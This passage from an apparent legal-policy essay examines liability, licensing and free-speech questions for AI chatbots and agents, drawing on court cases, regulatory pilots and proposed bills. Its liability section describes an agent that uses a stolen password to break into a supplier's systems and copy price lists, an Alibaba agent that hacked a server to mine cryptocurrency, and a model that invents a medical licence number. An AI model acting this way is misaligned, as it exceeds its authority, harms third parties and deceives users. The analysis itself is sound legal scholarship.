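Liang also claimed compensation for the false information. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. It thought strict liability would be unfair, because providers cannot fully predict or control what a model generates, and might hold back the industry. It then described three duties. A provider must strictly screen out illegal content. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning where major interests are at stake. It must also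 take the usual technical steps to improve accuracy, such as having the model look up relevant documents before answering.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, said the duty to keep out prohibited content is one of result, so a provider is at fault as soon as such content appears. For accuracy, a provider need only make reasonable efforts. The court found no fault in Liang's case because the provider had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat, and its model could look up documents. Liang also had not proved that he suffered any loss or that the false campus information had affected his application. Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed and the judgment is final.

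*Moffatt* and the Hangzhou ruling conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Rivers did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a contract, and the Hangzhou court accepted that a careless provider could be liable for false information. Moffatt had receipts and could point to an unexplained contradiction on the airline's website. Liang had no proof of loss, and the provider could list the precautions it had taken.

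In Hangzhou, the tenant would have a stronger case than Liang because she lost her home. The website would have to show that it warned her clearly when she asked about the deadline, since a notice in its user agreement might not be enough for such an important question. Its defence would be stronger if its chatbot had looked up the court's current rules before answering. The tenant probably could not hold the website to a promise by the chatbot to pay her rent if the date was wrong.

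## Could AI systems be licensed, and how far may the state restrict their advice?

Liang had already sued by the time the Hangzhou court decided what precautions a chatbot's provider should take. A licensing scheme sets the precautions in advance and makes the work lawful for anyone who takes them. For AI, the scheme must also settle who holds the licence. The holder could be a firm (as in finance and driving), the AI system itself, or a professional who signs off its work. Utah has tried a temporary waiver instead of a licence.

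### An AI law firm in England

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, approved Garfield.Law, the first firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Letters cost from £2 and filing a claim costs £50, according to LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK’s First AI-Only Law Firm*.

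Garfield needs a licence because it conducts litigation as well as explaining how to sue, and conducting litigation is reserved work in England. Its entry in the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* covers five of the six reserved activities.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* describes the safeguards at that firm, Garfield. The firm has to check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Its system cannot suggest case law, which language models are prone to invent, and it takes a step only when the client approves. Like every regulated law firm, Garfield must carry a minimum level of insurance. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

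As with a robo-adviser, the firm is the practitioner, so a dissatisfied client knows whom to pursue. It is less clear how closely anyone checks each claim. A baker can confirm that a customer owes her £600, but she probably can't tell whether the claim is legally sound. The register lists one person, co-founder Philip Young, as head of both legal practice and finance. The SRA says early claims get closer oversight, but its announcement gives no error figures.

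The SRA has authorised another AI-enabled firm, LawFairy, according to the International Bar Association's *Future of law*. Copying the model in the United States would be harder, because most states do not let nonlawyers own any part of a law firm. Utah and Arizona are exceptions.

### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company. It signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025 and announced it in January 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Doctronic's system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

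The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's published *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months, and either side can end it at any time. It suspends only the rules it lists, and anyone the system harms can still sue Doctronic. The company must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and where they can complain. It must also send the state monthly figures on how often its system and doctors agree. It must have adequate "financial resources" and cover any claims against the state agencies involved, but its listed obligations do not mention insurance for patients.

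According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may prescribe by itself. After that, doctors review a random sample of about 10 percent. These checks are better at finding common errors than rare ones. If the system makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 100 renewals, the chance that 250 renewals contain no such mistake is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 78 percent, so the system would probably pass. If it then made 10 such mistakes in 10,000 renewals, the sample would on average include only one.

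Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time, Deseret News (2026) reported. That figure does not establish that the renewals are safe, because it does not measure how serious the disagreements in the other 1 percent are.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that, about three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and the supervising clinicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit, and the results so far could not show how the system performs when no doctor checks a renewal first.

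In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that it had learned of the agreement late. The following month, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's records from an in-person provider. Without those records, the system may depend on the patient to mention a new diagnosis or another medicine.

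The waiver suspends the offence, so the lack of an offender no longer matters. The state's licensing division gives up its usual powers over the waived rules, and patients have to rely on ordinary civil claims. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it leaves open who should hold the licence afterwards.

### Software as the prescriber

Federal law, which Utah cannot waive, allows pharmacies to dispense certain drugs only on a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer them. Renewals meet this requirement while a licensed practitioner authorises each one. Once the system prescribes by itself, a prosecutor could question whether a licensed practitioner issued the prescription.

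The US Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would allow an AI system to qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. According to LegiList's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, the system would qualify if state law authorised it to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration had approved, cleared or authorised the system. OurCongress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists the bill as still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. An earlier version failed, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. This one will lapse too unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

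Neither of the bill's conditions requires a human check or insurance, though a state could add both. The bill does not identify who would be responsible for a bad prescription. A program loses nothing if a medical board suspends it, so a licence for software needs to be backed by a company with its own duties.

*The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel, suggests regulating generative AI in medicine more like a clinician than a device. The AI would have to train, pass tests, work under supervision and face continuing review. The comparison is useful because these systems, like doctors, handle too many kinds of problem for a regulator to test each one. But a doctor's knowledge and judgment change slowly, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight. A software licence should therefore apply to a particular version, with new tests after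 any substantial change.

### A professional who signs

A state could avoid creating new licences by requiring a licensed human to approve each output. Japan's guidance on contract software already allows such software if a lawyer checks and corrects the result. The person who approves the output is then the practitioner and can lose their licence. But this protects the public only if that person actually reviews the work, and review can easily stop, as it has among American debt collectors.

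In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), the Second Circuit held that a series of collection letters sent to a debtor named Clomon, who owed $9.42, broke the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which prohibits falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. The letters carried the printed signature of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time for a collection agency that sent about a million letters a year. Jackson had approved the standard wording and the general procedure, but he had not looked at Clomon's file or the letters themselves, and so had not formed any professional view about the debt.

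Computer records have since made a nominal review easier to prove. In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014), a federal judge in New Jersey found that a lawyer had spent about four seconds on a debt lawsuit before approving it, on a day when he reviewed more than 600. The judge ruled that the lawsuit misrepresented the lawyer's involvement. An appeals court later set the judgment aside, but only so that the judge could consider whether Bock had suffered the kind of injury required to sue in federal court.

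Courts do not always require a lawyer to read each debt collection letter. In 2018 a federal judge in Ohio ruled in favour of the law firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis because its lawyers were substantially involved in collecting debts before and after the letters went out. A firm can also avoid falsely implying that a lawyer has reviewed the account by stating in the letter that none has, as the Second Circuit accepted in *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005).

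A doctor who approved 1,000 AI renewals in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. That may be enough to renew a routine blood-pressure tablet, but not to renew a prescription for a patient with kidney disease who takes six other medicines. If the company advertised that a doctor had reviewed every renewal, a court could treat the claim as misleading for the same reason Jackson's signature was misleading. But *Clomon* interprets a statute on debt collection, so a medical board would need its own rule on what counts as review.

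A high rate of agreement between the doctor and the system could mean that the system was accurate or that she had stopped reading. A regulator could test whether she was checking properly by adding deliberate errors to her queue and counting how many she caught.

### Licensing rules and free speech

A state that requires a licence to give advice may be restricting speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Courts normally apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must prove that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Content-neutral laws face only "intermediate scrutiny", which requires them to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

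Some appeals courts used to give professionals' speech less protection than other speech. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned notices that California required pregnancy clinics to give their clients. The Court recognised two exceptions, for laws that require factual disclosures in commercial speech and for laws that regulate professional conduct and affect speech only incidentally.

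The software company Vizaline had a program that took written descriptions of property boundaries and drew them on satellite images for banks. Mississippi's licensing board for surveyors sued the company for unlicensed surveying and demanded that it give up its earnings. A trial judge dismissed Vizaline's free-speech claim, reasoning that licensing rules merely determine who may practise. In *Vizaline v. Tracy* (2020), the Fifth Circuit held that *NIFLA* had ruled out this reasoning. It sent the case back without deciding whether the board was regulating speech or conduct.

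A challenge to New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice has produced a fuller answer. Upsolve, a charity, wanted to train nonlawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts. The volunteers would explain which boxes to tick on the state's one-page form for answering a claim. Everyone agreed that the ban prohibited this. In the Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), Judge Richard Sullivan held that the ban restricted speech when applied to the volunteers, because it took effect only when they told a client what they thought. But he considered it content-neutral because it applied to legal advice of every kind, whether for debtors or creditors.

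The case returned to a trial judge, who dismissed it in March 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, found that New York restricted only advice to a particular person about their own case. Upsolve could publish its whole training guide, including the instructions on when to tick each box. Kaplan also reasoned that anyone willing to meet the requirements could get a licence and then speak freely.

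Upsolve could lawfully publish its guide online. If a chatbot asked the guide's questions one at a time and told the user which boxes to tick, a New York court could well call that advice to a particular person, even though the content would be almost identical.

The Supreme Court refused to hear Upsolve's appeal on 30 March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026). The refusal does not mean the justices agreed with the Second Circuit. The next day they decided a case that gives Upsolve's supporters new arguments.

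### What *Chiles* changed

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who used only conversation, challenged a Colorado law that forbade therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint because it let her support a client's identity but not help a client who wanted to change it. The majority said that calling speech a "treatment" does not turn it into conduct. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts had not examined the law strictly enough.

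The majority distinguished Colorado's law from ordinary licensing, which has traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, not the opinions its members may express. It also distinguished the law from malpractice claims, because those require the patient to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a health law that restricted speech by subject but favoured no viewpoint would raise a harder question. Justice Jackson dissented, warning that the ruling "threatens to impair States' ability to regulate the provision of medical care" (quoted by SCOTUSblog).

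*Chiles* does not overturn licensing laws, but it makes *Upsolve* less secure. The Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James*, a brief supporting the charity after Kaplan's ruling, argues that a law restricting speech by topic should face strict scrutiny. But New York's rule, unlike Colorado's, applies whatever the adviser recommends.

A state that barred chatbots from recommending one disputed treatment but let them recommend its rival would have the same problem as Colorado. Illinois's therapy law is easier to defend because it bars companies from offering AI therapy, whatever the chatbot says. Even so, Illinois could not rely on all of Kaplan's reasoning, because an AI system cannot qualify as a therapist in the way a volunteer can qualify as a lawyer, though its operator can hire a therapist. The state would have a stronger defence if it offered some route to approval.

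Laws against false claims to hold a licence are probably the safest from constitutional challenge, since states have long been able to punish fraud. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. A ban covering every fictional doctor would be more vulnerable than one limited to claims that could mislead somebody seeking care.

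### Is a chatbot's output anyone's speech?

These protections help an AI company only if the First Amendment covers its chatbot's output. The question arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to Character.AI characters. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds.

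Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She left open whether the output could be speech, and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question.

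The company's better argument may be its users' right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. A chatbot user could similarly claim a right to receive information, whether or not the chatbot has speech rights. The case for protection is stronger when a human uses AI to express an idea. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge in California blocked most of a law against deceptive election content at the request of a man who had made a parody video with AI.

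If Character Technologies claimed the output as its own speech, it would also help Pennsylvania's medical board attribute Emilie's false claims to the company. It could avoid that admission by relying on users' right to receive the replies.

### People who would otherwise get no advice

Debt cases provide some of the clearest figures on the need for cheap legal advice. They make up about a quarter of the lawsuits in New York's state courts, and defendants fail to respond in 70 to 90 percent of them, according to the Second Circuit. Kaplan cites estimates in Upsolve's complaint that more than 90 percent of defendants have no lawyer. Many of the claims are for debts the defendant has already paid or never owed, but a defendant who does not respond loses anyway and may have part of her wages taken.

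These figures, which come largely from Upsolve's side, do not show how many people advice would save, because some defendants never learn they have been sued and a chatbot cannot help with that. But the figures do change what counts as harm. Suppose 80 of 100 defendants would not respond, and a chatbot persuades 30 of them to file the form. If it causes 5 of those 30 to miss a defence, most of the 5 are no worse off than if they had ignored the lawsuit. If it tells one of the 20 who would have responded that she need not, she may lose a case she would have won.

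Medical errors can have worse consequences. A patient who cannot see a doctor may benefit from a $4 renewal that keeps her on her medicine, but a wrong renewal could injure someone who would have been safer without the renewal. Utah's figures cannot yet establish whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because they come from renewals that a practitioner authorised.

Texas widened access by exempting legal software that carries a disclaimer from its ban on unauthorised practice of law, without requiring supervision or insurance. The Solicitors Regulation Authority required both when it authorised Garfield, an AI-based law firm that still offers letters for £2. That weakens the argument that supervised AI must be expensive, though Garfield handles only one narrow kind of claim and mostly acts for businesses rather than the people they sue.

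## Which allocation of liability would close the gap?

Garfield's clients know who is responsible for its work because a regulator approved the firm before it opened. Most AI services have no such approval, so a legislature that wants someone to be liable for their outputs has to choose who. It could choose the user, the operator, the developer, a manager the company nominates, or the AI system itself. It must also decide whether to punish that party or only make it pay for the harm.

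Three cases help to compare the options. In each, one company developed the model and another operates the service:

- The pleadings: a woman without a lawyer asks a chatbot to help her reopen a lawsuit she has settled. It drafts dozens of hopeless motions. She believes in them and files them, and her opponent spends $300,000 responding.
- The false licence: a user of a companion service creates a psychiatrist character. When another user asks about its credentials, the model invents a medical licence number, and she puts off seeing a real doctor.
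- The break-in: a shop owner asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier. On its own initiative, the agent uses a stolen password to enter a wholesaler's computers and copies confidential price lists.

The break-in resembles real events. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Krook mentions an Alibaba agent that hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, though its task did not require this.

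| Allocation | Who is liable | What an enforcer or claimant must prove | Cases covered | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User liability | The litigant, the character's creator or the shop owner | The user intended the output or knowingly took the risk | None, on these facts | Outputs that the user neither wanted nor expected |
| Operator strict liability | The company running the service | The service produced a forbidden output | All three, if the statute forbids drafting pleadings | Insolvent operators and models that people run themselves |
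| Developer negligence | The company that trained the model | The developer was careless and this caused the harm | Probably the false licence, possibly the break-in | Failures that careful testing would have missed |
| Failure to prevent | The company that the statute designates | The output occurred; the company must then show that it took reasonable precautions | Probably the false licence; the others depend on the precautions | Harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions |
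| Named responsible person | A manager whom the company nominates | The manager held the post and neglected its duties | Any case in which the manager could have acted | Companies that nominate nobody, and failures no manager could prevent |
| Liability of the system | The AI system, or a fund attached to it | The system did the forbidden act, with some equivalent of intent if the offence requires it | All three in theory | Any loss larger than the fund |
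| Compensation without guilt | The developer or operator | The system's action caused a loss | The break-in; the others depend on the wording | Outputs that cause no measurable loss, and victims who never find out |

### Users who did not ask for it

The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021), by a committee that recommends changes to Singapore's laws, treats it as uncontroversial that anyone who intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm should be liable. Extending this liability to recklessness would cover users who know that an agent may break the law and use it anyway, while leaving developers free to build general-purpose tools.

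But none of the three users is guilty on these facts. The litigant believed in her motions, the character's creator took no part in the other user's conversation, and the shop owner only wanted a cheaper supplier. In a similar example from Krook, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme, a crime that may have no culprit.

Krook examines four parties in each of five scenarios and reports that nobody is liable in nine of the 20 outcomes. That figure exaggerates the gap because it counts parties rather than crimes. One of the four parties is always the AI system, which current law never holds liable, so the nine include the system even in the scenario where its user is plainly guilty.

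He proposes two ways to extend users' liability. One is an offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards. It could catch someone who tricks a chatbot into helping with a robbery, but he recognises that it could also catch researchers looking for weaknesses. It would not apply to the three cases, because nobody in them bypassed any safeguards.

Krook also proposes strict liability for users when a risk is common knowledge. He compares it to Britain's law on animals, under which someone who keeps a dangerous animal can be liable for the harm it does even if they were not at fault. The shop owner would be liable if it were well known that this agent stole passwords. If the agent had never done so before, Krook accepts that she would probably escape liability.

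The best objection to making users liable is that they can do little about the problem. The shop owner could choose a different agent or watch this one, but she cannot retrain it. Checking every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, and it is hard to know which steps matter. Krook points out that even sending an email can be critical if it contains confidential information.

### Operators, regardless of fault

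An operator is in a better position because it can adjust the system's instructions, monitor conversations and switch off a feature for every user at once. The Singapore Academy of Law suggests that, as automation increases, responsibility could pass from the user to the entity behind the system. Under strict liability, a prosecutor would need only the record of what the system did and proof of who was running it.

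That would be enough for the false licence and the break-in, if the offence covered acts by software. The pleadings are harder because filing a bad motion is not normally a crime. The legislature would have to forbid the drafting itself, perhaps by comparing the chatbot with an unlicensed human, as New York's S7263 does.

The argument against strict liability is that an operator could be liable even if it had done everything it could. A chatbot cannot reliably tell a hopeless motion from an unusual but valid one, so a cautious operator might stop it from drafting motions at all. Tenants with good defences would then lose the service along with litigants who have none.

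Krook supports strict liability for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole. He compares them to chemical manufacturers, which can be liable for pollution without being at fault. The comparison fits the break-in better than the pleadings, because a company can try to confine an agent to certain computers, much as a factory confines its waste, but whether a motion is harmful depends on the lawsuit. His proposal would not cover any of the three cases anyway, because none of them threatens society as a whole.

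### Developers who were careless

A developer can fix a fault in a model once for every service that uses it, which is a good reason to hold it liable if it was careless. Many countries already recognise criminal negligence. Singapore's Penal Code, for example, punishes negligent acts that cause death or serious injury. But the Singapore Academy of Law warns that other kinds of harm may not fit these offences. The loss in the pleadings case is purely financial, and even civil courts are often reluctant to make a careless party pay for a stranger's financial loss.

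The developer's carelessness would be easiest to prove in the false licence case. Spotlight PA's reporter obtained invented licence numbers from five services by asking simple questions, and a developer could have run the same test. In the break-in case, a developer could more plausibly say that it had not expected an agent to steal a password during an ordinary task if the break-in happened before the attack on Hugging Face became public.

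Mukherjee and Chang expect developers to argue that AI is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar defence from the maker of a home video recorder in a copyright case. But the recorder copied what its owner set it to copy, so the defence is much weaker when an AI system selects the unlawful act itself.

Developers may also argue that they followed normal industry practice. Krook explains that under British law, professionals are usually not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, as long as the practice is logical. So even if every developer skipped an obvious test, they could still be negligent.

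Some scholars define conduct as negligent when the probability of a harm multiplied by its size exceeds the expected benefit. Krook predicts that developers will point to benefits such as a cure for cancer. He objects that they cannot claim to predict the benefits accurately while insisting that nobody could have predicted the harms. A simpler answer is that the court should look at the particular precaution the developer left out, such as testing for false licence numbers, which would not delay a cure for cancer.

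The main weakness of negligence is uncertainty about what counts as reasonable care for a technology that changes so quickly. The Singapore Academy of Law worries that this could discourage useful work. It may also be impossible to establish why a complex system acted as it did. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that US Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms in a bill that would also override state AI laws. If that duty stayed vague, companies could have less guidance than some state laws already give them.

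### Companies that fail to prevent harm

In 2017 a Singapore train running in automatic mode hit a stationary train, injuring 38 people. The stationary train had lost a protective feature, so the moving train identified it as three cars long instead of six. According to the Singapore Academy of Law, investigators found no human error. If no individual was careless, a prosecutor cannot rely on negligence, however serious the injuries.

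The Academy suggests borrowing from workplace safety law, which requires employers to take all reasonably practicable measures to avoid harm. For AI, the duty could fall on whichever company is best placed to prevent the harm, given its resources and how closely it is involved with the system. Liability would depend on whether the company had taken the measures available to it, so investigators would not have to identify the exact cause of the harm.

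In the false licence case, the operator would struggle to defend itself because it could easily block replies that claim a medical licence. In the break-in case, a court could ask why the agent was able to use a stolen password and whether anything alerted the operator. In the pleadings case, it is practicable to check that the cited cases exist, but probably not to judge whether every motion has a chance of success.

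Britain already has offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud, but they apply only when an employee or other associate has committed the bribery or fraud. A version for AI would have to cover outputs that it would be an offence for a human to produce, or it would leave the same gap.

Krook prefers an Australian approach called "systems intentionality", under which a court can infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. He cites a 2024 decision by Australia's highest court about a training college that had removed safeguards from its enrolment process despite knowing the risk to students. Krook would treat an AI company with poor testing and a weak safety culture as reckless. This approach keeps a mental element in the offence, so a conviction still implies blame. But the college's removal of safeguards despite a known risk is much better evidence of recklessness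 than an AI company's failure to think of a safeguard at all.

The best objection to an offence of failing to prevent harm is that it puts a heavy burden on defendants, who may have to prove that they did enough. The Singapore Academy of Law would reserve such duties for exceptional situations in which the public strongly wants someone held accountable, and either the risk of serious harm is acute or the company has a particular moral duty to prevent it. Such a duty might be justified for agents that can attack computers, but probably not for chatbots that draft legal motions.

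### A manager with a name

The law could also require a company to nominate an individual, as the British government can for safety information about self-driving cars. Investigators would then know whom to question, and a manager at risk of prosecution would have a personal reason to delay an unsafe launch, which a fine on the company may not provide.

The company might nominate someone with responsibility but no power. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel of Uber's test car, pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no charges for its decisions about braking and staffing. A statute could reduce this risk by requiring the nominee to have authority to shut the system down and making the company liable too.

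Even a powerful manager cannot read every motion a chatbot drafts, so it would be fairer to punish the manager for neglecting a specific duty, such as the duty to act on complaints about false licences, than for every bad output.

### Charging the system

The Singapore Academy of Law notes that making the AI system itself liable might save courts from having to work out which component caused the harm and which company was responsible for it. But it rejects the idea, because criminal law exists mainly to influence human behaviour and it is unclear how punishment would deter or reform software.

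Krook adds that a ban would be either too narrow or too broad. If one agent is banned, its user can start another. Banning the whole model would take the service away from millions of people for whom it did nothing wrong.

A system with its own money could at least pay a victim. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent, the *peculium*, a fund that an enslaved person managed and could trade with. Enslaved people were not legal persons, so creditors sued the master. He was liable only up to the value of the fund, unless he had ordered the transaction, which made him liable in full. Krook discusses a modern proposal to group each user's agents into an "A-corp", which could make contracts and pay fines.

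If the shop owner's agents had a fund of $20,000 and the break-in cost the wholesaler $300,000, the wholesaler would be $280,000 short. The fund could leave the wholesaler worse off if it replaced the liability of the people and companies behind the agent. Compulsory insurance for the operator could provide more money without creating a new kind of legal person.

### Compensation and the SAFE AI Act

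The wholesaler may not care whether anyone is guilty as long as someone pays for its losses. A December 2026 discussion draft of the federal SAFE AI Act offered a version of this. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The break-in fits that description closely, because nobody asked the agent to enter the computers and the wholesaler had no connection to the service. The pleadings fit less well. The litigant's opponent is a third party, but the litigant asked for the motions and filed them herself, so the developer could deny that the model had taken an unintended action against anyone. The woman who received the false licence number was using the service, so she may not be a third party. A clause on developers could also fail to cover an operator whose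 instructions to the model caused the problem.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs said the draft bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger protections. A state could therefore still create its own offences. Hashim and colleagues criticise the 18-month delay before most of the measures would take effect.

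Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Compensation does nothing about an output that causes no measurable loss, such as a false licence number given to a state investigator. It also depends on the victim finding out what happened. If the wholesaler never discovers that an agent copied its price lists, the developer pays nothing and has less reason to prevent the next break-in.

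### How large should a penalty be?

A larger penalty can make up for harms that nobody detects. Suppose an unlawful output causes $300,000 of harm, and enforcers trace one in ten such outputs to the operator. If the penalty equals the harm, the operator's expected cost is only $30,000 per incident. It would not spend $100,000 on a safeguard to prevent the incident, even though that would save other people $300,000.

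To make the expected cost equal the harm, the penalty should be the harm divided by the probability of detection:

$300,000 ÷ 0.1 = $3 million

The operator would then expect to lose $300,000 per incident and would buy the safeguard. If the victim also recovered $300,000 in damages whenever enforcers caught the operator, a fine of $2.7 million would be enough. Better detection would reduce the total penalty needed, to $600,000 if enforcers traced half of all incidents.

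Nippon Life is seeking $10.3 million from OpenAI over legal costs of $300,000. That total would be about right as a deterrent if one in 34 such harms were detected. But a company that receives dozens of motions knows it has a problem, and citations to nonexistent cases often reveal the use of AI. Such harms are probably detected much more often than that in lawsuits, and much less often in private conversations about health.

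High penalties can also discourage companies from keeping records. If an operator cuts its chance of detection from one in 10 to one in 20 by deleting its logs, the expected cost of a $3 million penalty falls from $300,000 to $150,000. A legislature that relied on large penalties would also need to require record-keeping, and perhaps reduce the penalty for companies that report their own incidents.

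Penalties may be too low for the worst harms. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that state laws on the most advanced models cap liability at $1 million to $3 million, while a federal draft would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. Even if detection were certain, a $3 million penalty would be only 0.3 percent of the harm from a $1 billion disaster. Under the federal draft, a single violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million.

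### When larger penalties stop working

The calculation assumes that the operator can prevent the harm. If it cannot, it can only pay the penalty or close the service. Suppose a legal chatbot earns its operator $200,000 a year, saves its users $900,000 in legal fees, and causes one unavoidable harm of $300,000. An expected penalty of $300,000 would make the chatbot unprofitable, so the operator would close it, although it saves users three times the amount of the harm. Closing it would be the right result if it saved users only $50,000.

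The operator must also have enough money to pay. The table shows what happens when it does not, using the same $300,000 harm:

| Defendant | Penalty set by law | Most it can pay | Chance of detection | Expected cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy operator | $3 million | $3 million | 1 in 10 | $300,000 |
| Operator with $500,000 | $3 million | $500,000 | 1 in 10 | $50,000 |
| Individual with $20,000 running a downloaded model | $3 million | $20,000 | 1 in 100 | $200 |

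The operator with $500,000 would not buy the $100,000 safeguard. Raising the penalty to $30 million would not change this, because the operator would be bankrupt after paying the first $500,000. Enforcers would have to catch it six times in ten to bring its expected cost back to $300,000.

An operator may be unable to pay a penalty. Character Technologies was heavily in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, so a new $3 million penalty would have competed with many other claims. Compulsory insurance would help victims, and an insurer would have a reason to inspect the operator's safeguards before setting a price. But many legal systems restrict insurance against criminal fines, so insurance works better for compensation than for punishment.

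Models with freely available weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) are even harder to control. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run one without an account, so there may be no operator to sue and no record of the prompts. Krook thinks a developer would also be hard to hold liable, because nobody could show whether the agent had acted on its own or followed its user's instructions.

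Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot monitor the copies or switch them off. Liability can therefore influence only what the developer does beforehand, such as testing the model or deciding not to release it. Strict liability for everything that downloaded copies do would probably stop most developers from giving weights away, since they may earn nothing from a download and cannot limit the number of incidents. Negligence is a more moderate rule, because the developer would be liable only if the release was unreasonable given the tests. A developer that knew how easily people could remove the safeguards should not escape liability merely because someone did.

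### Punishment without fault

Criminal punishment normally expresses blame, so convicting an operator that took every reasonable precaution seems unfair. Multiplying the penalty adds a second kind of unfairness, because an operator that is caught also pays for harms that nobody traced. A company with 100 incidents would expect ten penalties of $3 million each, so it would pay roughly the $30 million of harm it caused. A small operator with one incident has a one in ten chance of a $3 million penalty, which would ruin it, and otherwise pays nothing.

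A common reply is that regulatory fines carry less blame than convictions. In the Singapore Academy of Law's example, a self-driving car runs a red light although its makers designed it to obey traffic laws, and a regulator's sanctions would serve mainly to get the fault fixed. The Academy also cites the Australian Law Reform Commission, which argues that calling minor breaches "criminal" weakens the stigma of a conviction for serious wrongdoing.

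This reply is persuasive about the stigma but not about the money. A $3 million fine can destroy a small company whatever the legislature calls it, and a regulator can usually impose one on weaker evidence than a criminal court would require. It would be fairer to make the amount depend on fault. An operator that had taken reasonable precautions would pay only for the actual harm, while one that had been careless or hidden the incident would pay the multiplied penalty. Multiplying the penalty for a careful operator would mainly push it to close the service, since it had no worthwhile safeguard left to buy.

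### Are new crimes necessary?

Criminal penalties are not needed for the pleadings. Compensation can cover the opponent's costs, and regulation can make the operator check citations and give clearer warnings, if the public wants that. Criminal penalties are also largely unnecessary for the false licence, because a regulator can order the operator to block the claims and fine it if it does not.

The break-in is the hardest case to leave to civil law, because a similar intrusion into a hospital could kill someone. But a criminal conviction after the first unexpected break-in would add little to full compensation and an order to suspend the agent. The Singapore Academy of Law also expects regulatory measures to be the better response in most cases, with criminal penalties for cases where the harm, the blame or the need for deterrence is greater.

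A new crime would be most useful if it punished people for failing to act after a warning that their program was causing harm. In 2018 a committee reviewing Singapore's Penal Code suggested two possible offences for discussion. One would punish people who create a risk by making, altering or using a computer program rashly or negligently, even if nobody is hurt. The other would require those in control of a program to take reasonable steps to stop harm once it has appeared. The second offence is narrower and leaves less doubt about who is responsible.

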